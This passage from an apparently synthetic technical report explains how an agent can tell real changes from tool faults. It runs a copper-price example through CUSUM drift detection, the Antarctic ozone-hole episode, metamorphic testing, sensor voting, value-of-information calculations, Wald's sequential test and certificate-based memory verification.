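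For soil moisture, the statistical method rejected 46.3% of the correct readings taken during rain (the paper's summary rounds this to "up to 45%") and still missed 50% of the artificial faults. Comparing a sensor with its neighbours failed because the soil varied from place to place, so one sensor barely reacted to a rainfall that sharply raised the readings of the other two. A hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 46.3% give a d′ of 0.09, so the method was hardly better than guessing in the rain. This figure is rough because the hit rate also covers faults in dry weather. For case temperature, the method rejected only 0.3% of the readings taken during rain, but it missed 77% of the faults.

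Changing the thresholds of the two simple rules did not solve the problem. A more tolerant SHORT rule accepted more of the rain readings overall, but it still rejected many soil readings from the first half hour, when the moisture jumps and the data are most valuable. Soil moisture hardly varies in dry weather, so a NOISE rule tolerant enough to accept rain readings missed most of the faults. For case temperature, a more tolerant rule rejected far fewer correct readings, but it missed three times the share of faults.

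This small study used simple methods and tested artificial faults. Gupchup and colleagues concede that more sophisticated techniques might reject fewer real events. They propose testing every fault detector on data that contain such events, a test that a detector tuned only on quiet periods would fail. They also suggest storing suspicious readings for a while. A spike caused by rain is indistinguishable from a fault when it begins, but the soil then dries gradually, a pattern that a one-off fault would not produce.

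### Drift that no single reading reveals

Some faults never produce a surprising value. Suppose the copper agent compares its tool with a second price feed, and the difference between them normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 15 dollars. Then the tool starts to read 15 dollars too low. No single reading looks odd, so a rule that checks readings one at a time will usually miss the shift. The agent needs to add up small pieces of evidence across readings.

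The usual method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give its recursion as

$$W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n)\},\qquad W_0=0,\qquad \ell(x)=\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Here $X_n$ is the latest reading, $f_0$ is the distribution of readings before the change, and $f_1$ is the distribution after it. The quantity $\ell$ is positive when the reading is more probable after a change than before it, and negative when it is less probable. The agent adds $\ell$ to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*. Without the resets, a long run of good readings could push the total so far below zero that a later fault would go unnoticed for longer.

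For a downward shift of one standard deviation, $\ell$ is the shortfall in standard deviations minus one half. A tool that reads 15 dollars low has an average shortfall of 1, so the total grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten readings. In tables from JMP, a maker of statistical software, CUSUM takes an average of 10.4 readings to detect this shift, compared with 44 for a conventional chart that tests each reading separately. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms in this comparison, averaging one every 465 readings against one every 370. For a shift a quarter as large, CUSUM takes 139 readings and the conventional chart takes 281.

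A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated series whose average rises at the 500th observation by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it sets off a false alarm at observation 112. These results come from a single run, and other runs would give different delays.

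There is a general limit on how good this exchange can be. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length to false alarm, γ, as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change occurs. When γ is large, no method can have an average delay much below

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I}$$

where *I*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the readings are before and after the change. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare. The logarithm is good news for a patient agent, since going from one false alarm per thousand readings to one per million only doubles the delay. Small changes are much more of a problem. For a shift in the average of a bell curve, *I* is proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to detect.

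CUSUM raises an alarm when the readings change, but does not identify the cause. If the agent applied it to the copper price itself, a real market trend would set it off just as a drifting tool would. Applying it to the difference between two feeds removes most of the market's movement, but then the alarm does not show which feed has drifted.

Nikiforov (1995), in *A generalized change detection problem*, studied how to detect a change and also identify which of several possible changes has occurred. This is harder than detection alone, and statisticians had mostly ignored the identification part. Nikiforov defined a criterion that covers both tasks, proved a lower bound on it and gave an algorithm that approaches the bound in the limit. Tartakovsky (2021), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Joint Sequential Changepoint Detection and Identification*, extends the theory to readings that depend on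 one another and to changes whose exact size is unknown. An agent that waits longer has more evidence about the cause but leaves the fault undetected for longer. Waiting helps only if the possible changes produce different readings, and the copper slump and the switch to short tons produce nearly the same ones.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story of a monitoring system rejecting a real event is about the ozone layer. Bowman (1986) reports that ozone above two British stations in Antarctica had fallen, especially in October, from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, mostly since 1976. (One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure.) British scientists announced the loss in May 1985, although a NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the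 Lawrence Hall of Science, explains that NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, gives a different account in a letter that appears in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The satellite made some 50 million ozone measurements a year, and a few were bound to be bad because of transmission errors and similar problems. The software flagged values below 180 units as possibly wrong but did not delete them. McPeters considered this limit reasonable because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

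The limit also had a technical basis. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software calculated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside this range. A very low reading was therefore less accurate than usual, as well as surprising, even when ozone really was very low.

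In mid-1984 the team, which was running about nine months behind, processed the data for October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in flags. Stray transmission errors would not produce a cluster of low values over one region in one season, so the cause had to be systematic. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. It then looked for a ground measurement. The South Pole station, which the team knew to be reliable, had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180.

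The satellite readings were correct. The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers there had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The team had good reason to be cautious, since the satellite readings were unprecedented and the South Pole figures were normal. Readings from Halley Bay, a British station, would have supported the satellite data, but they were not in the archive the team used. New data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite results in October 1984. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out between the submission and the conference.

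According to McPeters, the story that the computer threw the data out began when a colleague who was not directly involved in the processing at the time gave a wrong answer in a television interview. Joseph Farman, who led the British work, gave a less charitable account. In an interview that a reader quotes below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he recalled that the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking at the flags. Farman did not work at NASA, and Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team. The conference summary favours Bhartia and McPeters's version, because the team submitted it about five months before Farman's paper appeared.

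The same team had an earlier warning. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) describes working for the team in 1978, when it was reprocessing satellite data from 1970 and 1971. He plotted where the software had failed to produce a believable value and found that implausibly low readings, below a limit he remembered as 200 units, came mostly from the Antarctic. The senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour, but they had no way to tell a fault from a real event and left the matter unresolved.

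Schmidt blames poor communication between groups of researchers more than overconfidence in algorithms. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia, reporting values of around 200 units and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there passed the question on to their team in Maryland, which did not process that month's data until the following June.

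## Which follow-up checks separate which explanations

NASA's ozone team chose a sensible check when it compared its satellite's readings with those from the South Pole station, even though an error at the station misled the team. If ozone had fallen, the station should have measured low values too, and if the satellite was faulty, the station should have measured normal ones. More readings from the same satellite would have helped much less, because a real loss and a lasting instrument fault would both have produced low values again.

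A check is informative only if the explanations predict different results for it. Suppose the first reading was $o$ and a follow-up check gives the result $r$. The odds between two explanations then become

$$\frac{P(E_1\mid o,r)}{P(E_2\mid o,r)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid o)}{P(E_2\mid o)}\times\frac{P(r\mid E_1,o)}{P(r\mid E_2,o)}$$

If the last fraction is 1, the odds stay where they were. The agent can estimate that fraction before making the call by writing down what each explanation predicts. If every explanation predicts the same result, the check is not worth running, however easy it is.

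### Six checks on the copper price

The copper agent expected about 10,000 dollars per tonne and received 9,072. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation for six kinds of check, one of which, varying the request, has two versions. Under the table's assumptions, the true price is still about 10,000 dollars unless the market has fallen, a source change is a switch to short tons, and a caller error is a request for the wrong delivery date.

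| Check | World change | Source change | Tool malfunction | Caller error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | About 9,072 again | About 9,072 again | A different figure if the fault has passed, otherwise 9,072 | About 9,072 again |
| Ask for yesterday's price, on record as 10,010 | 10,010 | 9,081, unless old prices kept the old unit | 10,010 if only the live price is faulty | Yesterday's price for the wrong date |
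| Vary the request: ask for the price per pound | 4.115 | 4.536 | Often a figure that does not fit 9,072 | 4.115 |
| Vary the request: ask for another delivery date | A different price | A different price | The same price if the tool is stuck | The same price if the server ignores the date |
| Read the timestamp, version and changelog | Fresh, nothing new | A new version or a notice of new units | Often an old timestamp | A delivery date the agent did not want |
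| Ask a feed with separate data | About 9,072 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | About 10,000, if the agent asks correctly this time |
| Wait a few days | Ordinary movements around 9,072 | Ordinary movements around 9,072 | A return to normal, or no movement at all | Ordinary movements around 9,072 |

Repeating the call is the easiest check, but it does the least to separate the explanations. It can expose a passing fault, such as a garbled transmission, but the market, the provider's unit and the agent's own mistake will all be the same a second later. Suppose half of all malfunctions clear by the second call, and the other three explanations give about 9,072 again 98% of the time. A second reading of about 9,072 then raises the probability of a real slump only from 27.2% to 27.5%.

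Dip and colleagues tested whether repeating calls helps when a tool makes the same error every time. They had agents count records in a simulated catalogue with such a fault. The agents gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs, and in 74.4% when the harness sent every call twice and returned the second answer. Repetition did help the agents with the temporary faults in *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark that includes both temporary and permanent faults.

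Timestamps and version numbers often come with the return, so checking them may not take another call. A price left over from last spring should have an old timestamp if the timestamp records when the market set the price, but it will look fresh if the timestamp records when the server answered. A return that includes the unit and delivery date can show at once that the source changed or the caller made an error. Records that show no problem are weaker evidence, because they would appear after either a real slump or an unannounced change of unit.

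Checking a second feed is the best way to find out whether the market has moved. Suppose the second feed has a 95% chance of also returning about 9,072 after a real slump, and a 2% chance under each of the other explanations. If it does return about 9,072, the probability of a slump rises from 27% to 95%. But if both feeds resell the same provider's data, a change of unit at that provider would alter both. The 2% for source change then becomes 95%, and a second reading of about 9,072 raises the probability of a slump only to 29%. If the second feed returns 10,000 instead, the market probably hasn't fallen, but the agent still can't tell which of the other three explanations is right.

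Waiting and querying the tool again reveals temporary faults and stuck values. Copper usually moves by about 150 dollars a day, so a tool that returns exactly 9,072 on three consecutive trading days has probably stopped updating. But waiting does not help the agent distinguish a price slump from a switch to quoting the price per short ton.

### Asking for an answer already on record

Software testers often cannot tell whether a program's answer is right, but they can test it on a case where they know the answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that searches a sorted list and reports that an item is missing. To confirm this directly, the tester would have to read the whole list, which may be a huge database. Chen and colleagues suggest searching instead for an entry that is certainly in the list. If the program doesn't return the entry's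 position, it is faulty. They also warn that tests on a live system should not change its data, so an agent should use only read-only requests for these checks.

The copper agent recorded yesterday's price as 10,010. It can ask the tool for yesterday's price and see whether it gets the same figure. The probabilities of getting 10,010 back are again invented:

| Explanation | Before the check | Probability of getting 10,010 | After 10,010 | After any other answer |
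|---|---|---|---|---|
| World change | 27% | 0.98 | 77% | 1% |
| Source change | 65% | 0.10 | 19% | 90% |
| Tool malfunction | 2% | 0.50 | 3% | 2% |
| Caller error | 5% | 0.05 | 1% | 8% |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding the products gives 0.345, the overall probability of getting 10,010. A real slump accounts for 0.266 of that, so a result of 10,010 makes a slump about 77% likely. With the costs assumed earlier, the agent should trust a price that is at least 71.4% likely to be right, so it can act on 9,072 after this one call. Any other result would make a source change much more likely, and the figure could also show what changed. If the tool returns 9,081, which is 10,010 multiplied by 0.9072, the agent can identify the change of unit and correct for it.

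The 0.10 is the weakest number in this calculation. A provider might quote new prices in short tons and leave the old ones unchanged, so yesterday's price would still come back as 10,010. If most providers did this, the probability of 10,010 under source change might be 0.70 instead, and the same result would raise the probability of a real slump only to 36%. Requesting a known price also tests only the parts of the tool that the request passes through, so it can miss an error in the live price if the tool keeps past prices in a separate table.

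Some known answers are also useless for detecting a particular fault. An agent that suspects a weather tool has switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit should not ask it about a day when the temperature was −40, because −40 is the same on both scales.

### Varying the request

An agent can also test a tool without knowing the correct answer, by making a second request whose answer must relate to the first answer in a known way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu named this approach metamorphic testing. Their examples include a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to verify that a route is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest route back must have the same length. If the program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

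Li and colleagues use comparisons like this to find out whether a commercial service has ignored a filter. They make one call without the filter, one with a valid value and one with a slightly wrong value, and compare the number of results and the first five records. If the wrong value gives the same results as no filter, the server has discarded that value. If it gives no results while the valid value gives some, the server has probably searched for a term it doesn't use. They write that these judgments require all three responses, not just one. Dip and colleagues use a simpler check, in which they change a filter's value and see whether the number of results changes. It caught 26 of 28 misnamed filters that real services had ignored.

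These comparisons need enough data. Li and colleagues tested 19 free-text filters and found nine that seemed to have no effect, but the evidence was conclusive for only two, both in searches with more than 246 million results. The other seven searches had between 2 and 50 results, so a working filter might have had nothing to remove. Requiring result counts to match exactly can also be too strict, since one of their queries returned 3,216,043 results and then, two calls later, 3,216,042.

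Comparing calls can't reveal that a request works as written but is for the wrong thing. In another of their experiments, a car-listing service described its condition filter as "used or new". Language models asked to find certified pre-owned cars chose "used" in all 23 attempts, although the service also accepted a code for certified cars. The filter worked, and the service returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. Detecting this caller error requires knowing what the user wanted.

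The agent can tell a slump in the copper price from a change of unit by asking for the price per pound. Repeating the original query or waiting cannot separate the two. A tonne is 2,204.6 pounds and a short ton is 2,000, so 9,072 dollars is 4.115 dollars per pound if the price is still per tonne and 4.536 if it is now per short ton. This check works only if the tool looks up the price per pound separately. If the tool just divides 9,072 by 2,204.6, the agent will get 4.115 in both cases.

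### What faulty sensors look like

An agent can predict what a malfunction would do only if it knows how tools tend to break. Engineers have studied this for physical sensors, and many of the patterns they found have counterparts in data feeds.

In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan looked for three patterns in four sets of real data. A stuck sensor keeps returning the same value, usually one that is far too high or too low. A spike is a single reading far from the rest, such as a humidity value about three times as high. In a noisy stretch, the readings vary much more than usual, as one vibration sensor's did when its supply voltage dropped. In a price feed, a stored price that never updates would look like a stuck sensor, and a figure with garbled digits would look like a spike.

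Calibration errors are harder to spot. An offset adds the same amount to every reading, a gain error scales the readings, and drift is a change in the sensor's calibration over time. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high still follows the cycle of day and night, so its data have a normal shape. The same is true of a price feed that switches to short tons, which is a gain error. Sharma and colleagues call detecting such errors an open problem unless one has the true values or a model of how the sensor should behave.

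Fault rates also vary enormously, from less than 0.01% of the readings in one six-month data set to nearly 20% in a three-month one. An agent that bases its prior for malfunction on someone else's tools could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

A real event usually affects several neighbouring sensors, while a fault usually affects one. Sharma and colleagues found no correlation between faults at different places or times in their data. So if five neighbouring rain gauges rise at the same time, the cause is probably rain, but a spike in only one of them is probably a fault.

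### Letting neighbouring sensors vote

*Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Krishnamachari and Iyengar, 2004) turns this difference into a simple rule. Each sensor reports either an event or no event, and keeps its own reading only if at least half of its neighbours' readings match. Under the paper's assumptions, this threshold minimizes the average number of errors, and applying it doesn't require knowing how common faults are.

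Suppose each sensor has four neighbours and a 10% chance of being wrong. Far from the edge of an event, the vote corrects a wrong reading if at most one neighbour is also wrong (a probability of about 95%). It overturns a correct reading only if at least three neighbours are wrong (0.4%). In Krishnamachari and Iyengar's simulation of 1,024 sensors on a grid, voting corrected 85–95% of faults when up to 10% of the sensors were faulty. *Comments on "Distributed Bayesian algorithms"* (Chen, Lam and Fan, 2005) corrected several errors in Krishnamachari and Iyengar's paper, but the calculation above supports that paper's main result.

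Voting works badly at an event's edge, where neighbours can disagree even though all of them are right. If two of a sensor's four neighbours are on the other side of the edge, the vote overturns a correct reading about 16% of the time, roughly forty times as often as in the interior. Brass, Na and Shin (2013) proved in *Local Event Boundary Detection with Unreliable Sensors* that errors fall exponentially with the expected number of neighbours, but only for sensors farther from the edge than the distance over which they vote. Voting over a longer distance brings in more neighbours but also puts more sensors close to the edge. If an event is narrow enough, even the sensors in its middle have most of their neighbours outside it, and the vote erases the event.

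Voting is harder still when there is more than one kind of event. Kordmahalleh, Sefidmazgi and colleagues (2016), in *A Fault-Tolerant Distributed Detection of Two Simultaneous Events in Wireless Sensor Networks*, simulated 200 sensors and two different events. Each sensor counted an event as real if three of five neighbouring sensors had detected it. Voting reduced the error rate from 6.5% to 1.5% when no sensors were faulty, but only from 17.5% to 11% when 12% of the sensors were faulty.

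The edge problem also applies to prices. An agent might treat other metals as copper's neighbours and suspect a malfunction when only the copper price moves. If a strike at a large copper mine caused such a move, this check would lead the agent to reject a correct price.

A better method would consider how strongly each neighbour should react. *Model Selection Approach for Distributed Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Nandi, Dewanji and colleagues, 2018) studies events confined to a single hexagonal cell, such as a buried mine. The sensor in that cell is more likely to detect the event than the six sensors around it, so the method gives its report more weight than any one neighbour's. If each neighbour has a 20% chance of detecting the mine, all six will miss it 26% of the time. Their failure to detect it is therefore only weak evidence that the central sensor is broken, yet a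 majority vote would overrule that sensor by six to one.

*Online Fault-Tolerant Dynamic Event Region Detection in Sensor Networks via Trust Model* (2016) is about events whose area changes over time. Each sensor belongs to a "virtual community" and has a trust index, which depends on votes from its neighbours and changes as new readings come in. If a sensor's trust falls below a threshold, the system temporarily ignores its reading. This is more flexible than labelling the sensor permanently broken, but at the edge of the event region, the neighbours on one side may still support a faulty reading, which leads to a false alarm or a miss.

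Voting and trust both fail when neighbours share a fault. Krishnamachari and Iyengar assume that faults are independent because most come from manufacturing defects rather than a sensor's location. The data from Sharma and colleagues support this assumption for physical sensors. It is much weaker for data feeds, since several tools may resell one provider's figures. If three of four feeds switch to short tons together, a vote will reject the only one that still quotes per tonne. Comparing each source with its own past avoids this problem. Sharma and colleagues found that such a method could detect the start of a long fault even when every sensor failed at once, although it raised more false alarms than the other methods they tried.

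### Finding the fault from the equations it breaks

A vote counts how many sources agree, but which ones agree also matters. Engineers who monitor machinery use this in a method called fault isolation. They choose several equations that hold when everything is working and calculate the difference between the two sides of each, called the residual. Different faults disturb different sets of equations, so the pattern of residuals helps identify the fault. For example, if one of three thermometers in a room disagrees with the other two, and those two agree with each other, the first is probably wrong.

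The copper agent can write three equations from the checks above. The tool's price should match a second feed's, its price for yesterday should match the agent's record, and its price per tonne should be 2,204.6 times its price per pound.

| Cause | Tool's price minus second feed's | Yesterday's figure minus the record | Price per tonne minus 2,204.6 × price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
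| Switch to short tons | −928 | −929 | −928 |
| One garbled price | −928 | 0 | −928 |
| Wrong delivery date | −928 | Not 0 | 0 |
| Error in the second feed | Not 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real slump leaves the equations balanced, because each compares two figures for the same moment and the market's movement cancels out. A large surprise with all three residuals near zero therefore points to a real change. Dip and colleagues use the same kind of equation for databases, where the records that meet a condition and those that don't must add up to the total.

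Real residuals are never exactly zero, so each equation needs a threshold. The exact threshold hardly matters here, because the gap of 928 dollars is far larger than the usual difference of about 15 dollars between the two feeds.

The method can separate two causes only if they break different equations. If the provider switched to short tons for new prices only, the pattern would match that of one garbled price. If the tool served a price from last spring in both units, only the first equation would break, just as it would if the second feed were wrong. A timestamp or a third feed could separate those two. A garbled price combined with an error in the second feed can also look like a garbled price alone. The worst case is a wrong price that originates today with a provider that both feeds depend on. It reaches both feeds and both units, leaves yesterday's figure intact, and produces the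 same three zeros as a real slump.

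## What a verification call costs and when it is worth making

Asking the copper tool for yesterday's price can give an agent grounds to act on a reading it should otherwise leave alone. This request is a verification call, an extra tool call whose only purpose is to test an earlier result. Such calls have drawbacks that keep an agent from testing every result, and the fee is often the smallest of them.

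### What the agent pays

Fees for single calls tend to be low. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when tool calls are worth making, the calls GPT-5.5 chose to make over a whole task cost a total of $0.94 in one case and $5.80 in another.

Model providers also charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A check adds a request and a result to the agent's history, which the model processes again at every later step. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) note that this repeated input can make up a substantial share of a coding agent's costs. A 500-token result processed again at 30 later steps adds 15,000 tokens. At 0.30 dollars per million tokens, that costs less than half a cent, but an agent that checks everything adds this cost with every check. The extra text also takes up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can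 process at once.

Checks take time and use up requests. Many providers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and many harnesses limit how many calls an agent can make per task, so a check may use up a call needed for the task. Some checks also change what they inspect, as when opening a message marks it as read. Asking a person takes up their attention.

Finally, the check itself can mislead, as the South Pole station's readings misled NASA's ozone team.

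### The value of information

A check is useful to a decision only if some result of it would change that decision. The value of information measures this. It is the payoff the agent can expect if it decides after seeing the result, minus the payoff it can expect if it decides now:

$$V=\sum_r P(r\mid o)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid o,r]\;-\;\max_a E[u(a)\mid o]$$

Here *a* is an action, such as buying or holding, *u*(*a*) is its payoff, and *r* is a possible result of the check. The agent should run the check if *V* is greater than the check's cost. *ToolGate* (2026) applies this rule to agents that work with images and traces it to work by Howard in 1966.

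Suppose the copper agent gains 2,000 dollars by acting on a real fall, loses 5,000 by acting on a false one, and gains nothing by holding. These are the same stakes as before, now measured against doing nothing, so the agent should still act only if the probability that the fall is real is above 71.4%. At 27%, acting would lose about 3,100 dollars on average, so the agent holds, with an expected gain of 0.

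Suppose the agent first asks the tool for yesterday's price. In about 35% of cases, the tool returns the recorded 10,010. A real fall is then 77% likely, and acting gains about 402 dollars on average. In the other 65%, the agent holds, as it would have without the check. The check is therefore worth 0.345 × 402, or about 139 dollars, before subtracting its own cost. The table gives the value of other checks, using the probabilities from the previous section.

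| Check | How often the agent can then act | Probability that the fall is real when it acts | Value before its own cost, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Never | – | 0 |
| Ask for yesterday's price | 35% | 77% | 139 |
| Ask a feed with separate data | 27% | 95% | 443 |
| Ask a feed that resells the same data | Never | – | 0 |
| A perfect check | 27% | 100% | 543 |

Repeating the call is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision. A second reading of 9,072 would barely raise the probability that the fall is real, and any other figure would lower it. The last row is an upper limit, so any check of this reading is worth at most 543 dollars to this decision.

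The check's value of 139 dollars depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of getting 10,010 after a change of unit. If that chance is above about 14%, a result of 10,010 no longer justifies acting, and the check is worth nothing. Delay also lowers the value. If checking takes so long that the gain from a real fall shrinks from 2,000 to 1,500 dollars, the check is worth only about 5 dollars. But the calculation leaves out one benefit of the check, which is that identifying a change of unit would let the agent correct every later price.

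Checking is worth most when the agent is nearly undecided. With these stakes, a perfect check is worth 20 dollars if the agent thinks a fall is 1% likely, 1,429 dollars at the threshold of 71.4%, and 250 dollars at 95%. For an unremarkable return that has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, it is worth 5 dollars.

An agent's designer can't easily measure these values from past runs because, as *ToolGate* points out, a run in which the agent made the call doesn't show what would have happened without it. Models left to decide for themselves don't seem to follow the rule closely. *To Call or Not to Call* describes their decisions as "not yet principled". *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even when they could answer directly, and that prompting gives only limited control over this. Both papers study tool calls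 in general, and verification calls could differ.

An explicit calculation can help an agent decide when to verify. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from asking the user a question against the burden of answering it. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, and its advantage was largest when questions were burdensome.

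### When to stop checking

One check often leads to another, so the agent also needs a rule for when to stop. The classic rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a plan in which the investigator sets an acceptable risk for each wrong choice, then gathers cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose.

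Let $E_1$ be a real fall and $E_0$ no fall. After each result $r_k$, the agent adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total:

$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(r_k\mid E_1)}{P(r_k\mid E_0)},\qquad A=\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

It accepts the fall when the total reaches *A*, rejects it when the total reaches *B*, and otherwise gathers more evidence. α is the acceptable risk of accepting a false fall, and β of rejecting a real one. CUSUM keeps the same kind of total but has no lower threshold, because it is designed to detect a change that could come at any time.

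With both risks at 5%, the thresholds are 2.94 and −2.94, or evidence of 19 to 1 in either direction. Agreement from a separate feed adds 3.86, which ends the test. Getting 10,010 for yesterday's price adds 2.20, which isn't quite enough. A repeated 9,072 adds 0.015, so the agent would need about 200 repeats, even if each one were fresh evidence.

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that this test needs, on average, no more observations than any other test with the same error rates. Their result covers repeated observations of one kind, but an agent must also choose which check to make next. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the problem to several sources that differ in price, delay and ability to tell the two classes apart.

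When the stakes are in dollars, the agent can use them to calculate how likely a change must be before it stops checking and decides. Suppose the only available check is a separate feed that costs 100 dollars. With the copper stakes, the agent should hold without checking if a fall is less than 10% likely, act without checking if it is more than 96% likely, and buy the check in between. If the feed costs 1,000 dollars, the agent should buy it only when a fall is between 55% and 78% likely. Above about 1,330 dollars, the check is never worth buying.

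So an agent that has passed the threshold for acting may still have good reason to check. After yesterday's price comes back as 10,010, the agent could act and expect to gain 402 dollars. But checking the separate feed is now worth about 1,040 dollars, more than twice its value before the first check, because it could prevent a loss the agent is about to risk.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applied Wald's test to language models. Three models answered a question and criticised one another's answers in rounds. After each round, a judge model scored how much they agreed, and the test determined whether to stop. On school mathematics problems, this took about 4 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate, and accuracy was 97% instead of 99%. On multiple-choice exam questions, the judge's score was almost useless for telling right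 answers from wrong ones. The test's running total hardly changed, so nearly every debate ran to the limit of eight rounds, using 2.1 times as many model calls as the fixed debate for about the same accuracy.

A sequential test needs a limit on the number of checks in case they are uninformative. It also assumes that, whichever explanation is true, the result of each check is independent of the others. In Morandi's simulations with a target error rate of 5%, the actual rate was below 2% when successive scores were independent and about 7% when they were strongly correlated.

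### Trusting, verifying or solving afresh

The best evidence on when checking is worthwhile comes from a slightly different problem, in which the tools work but the agent's memory is out of date. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give the example of an assistant that pays a friend back for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and stores the account for next time. If someone else later gets the phone number and the assistant relies on its memory, it will pay a stranger.

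Ren and Zhang built StaleWorld, a set of 787 tasks in simulated apps for payments, music, email, notes and files. The agent attempted each task in six sessions and kept its memory between sessions. In one version of each task, the researchers altered the databases after the third session, without any notice, version number or error message. In the paired control version, nothing changed.

The control matters because agents also get better with practice. With ordinary retrieval memory, which finds a similar past task and reuses its result, accuracy fell from 0.784 before the change to 0.184 after, a drop of 0.600. In the control, accuracy rose from 0.786 to 0.834 over the same sessions. The agent would presumably have improved too without the change, so Ren and Zhang estimate the effect of the change as −0.648.

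They compared this memory with solving every task afresh and with Derivation-Certificate Memory, which stores a certificate with each result. A certificate is a short list of read-only requests and the values they returned when the agent first solved the task. For the dinner payment, it records which contact and email address belong to the phone number. Before the agent reuses a result, the harness repeats those requests without using the language model. If every value still matches, the agent reuses the result. Otherwise, it solves the task again.

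The table shows the last three sessions. Accuracy and cost are for the 700 tasks in the main comparison. The wrong-target actions, such as payments to the wrong person, are from 849 sessions of tasks that required an action. Cost is one unit per data request, plus five per model call and one per thousand tokens.

| Policy | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy after a change | Wrong-target actions after a change | Cost per success after a change |
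|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the memory | 0.834 | 0.184 | 143 | 379.1 |
| Verify with core certificates | 0.807 | 0.706 | 1 | 162.9 |
| Solve afresh | 0.724 | 0.689 | 1 | 219.3 |
| Know exactly when the memory is stale | 0.807 | 0.719 | 1 | 127.2 |

After a change, core certificates were slightly more accurate than solving afresh and cost 25.7% less per success. Solving afresh failed mostly because the agent ran out of steps, which is why a memory is worth having. When nothing had changed, certificates cost about 5% more per success than trusting the memory, a small increase for avoiding the collapse in the first row.

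When Ren and Zhang altered only unrelated records, none of 3,271 certificate checks rejected a result that was still right. In the first session after a relevant change, the certificates rejected all 537 outdated results. These perfect scores are less impressive than they look because Ren and Zhang designed both the changes and the core certificates, and had confirmed before the experiment that every certificate would reject its task's altered data.

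A fairer test used 87 other tasks with no prewritten certificates, so the language model wrote its own. These caught 34 of 37 outdated results. Accuracy after a change was 0.559, about the same as the 0.552 for solving afresh, and the cost per success was 23% lower.

The choice between verifying and solving afresh follows a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the stored result is still valid. Verifying is cheaper when

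$$C_{\text{verify}}<p\,(C_{\text{solve}}-C_{\text{reuse}})$$

If solving takes 100 units, reusing a result takes 10, and the result is 80% likely to be valid, then a check is worth making if it takes less than 72 units. If the check takes 5 units, skipping it and trusting the memory is better only if a wrong result does less than 115 units of damage. That limit rises to 590 if the result is 99% likely to be valid.

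Checking an answer that depends on many records can amount to solving the task again. In a simplified simulation, Ren and Zhang found that certificates nearly halved the cost when an answer depended on one record, but saved nothing when it depended on many. A cruder check, which rejected a result whenever anything nearby had changed, gave false alarms in up to 41% of cases.

Expiry dates worked less well than certificates. In longer runs with changes at irregular times, a memory that expired after two sessions had an accuracy of 0.696 after changes. A version of the certificates that also showed the model which values had changed reached 0.891, at about half the cost per success over the whole run. The expiring memory did unnecessary work when nothing was changing and still missed changes that came between renewals.

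### What a compact certificate can miss

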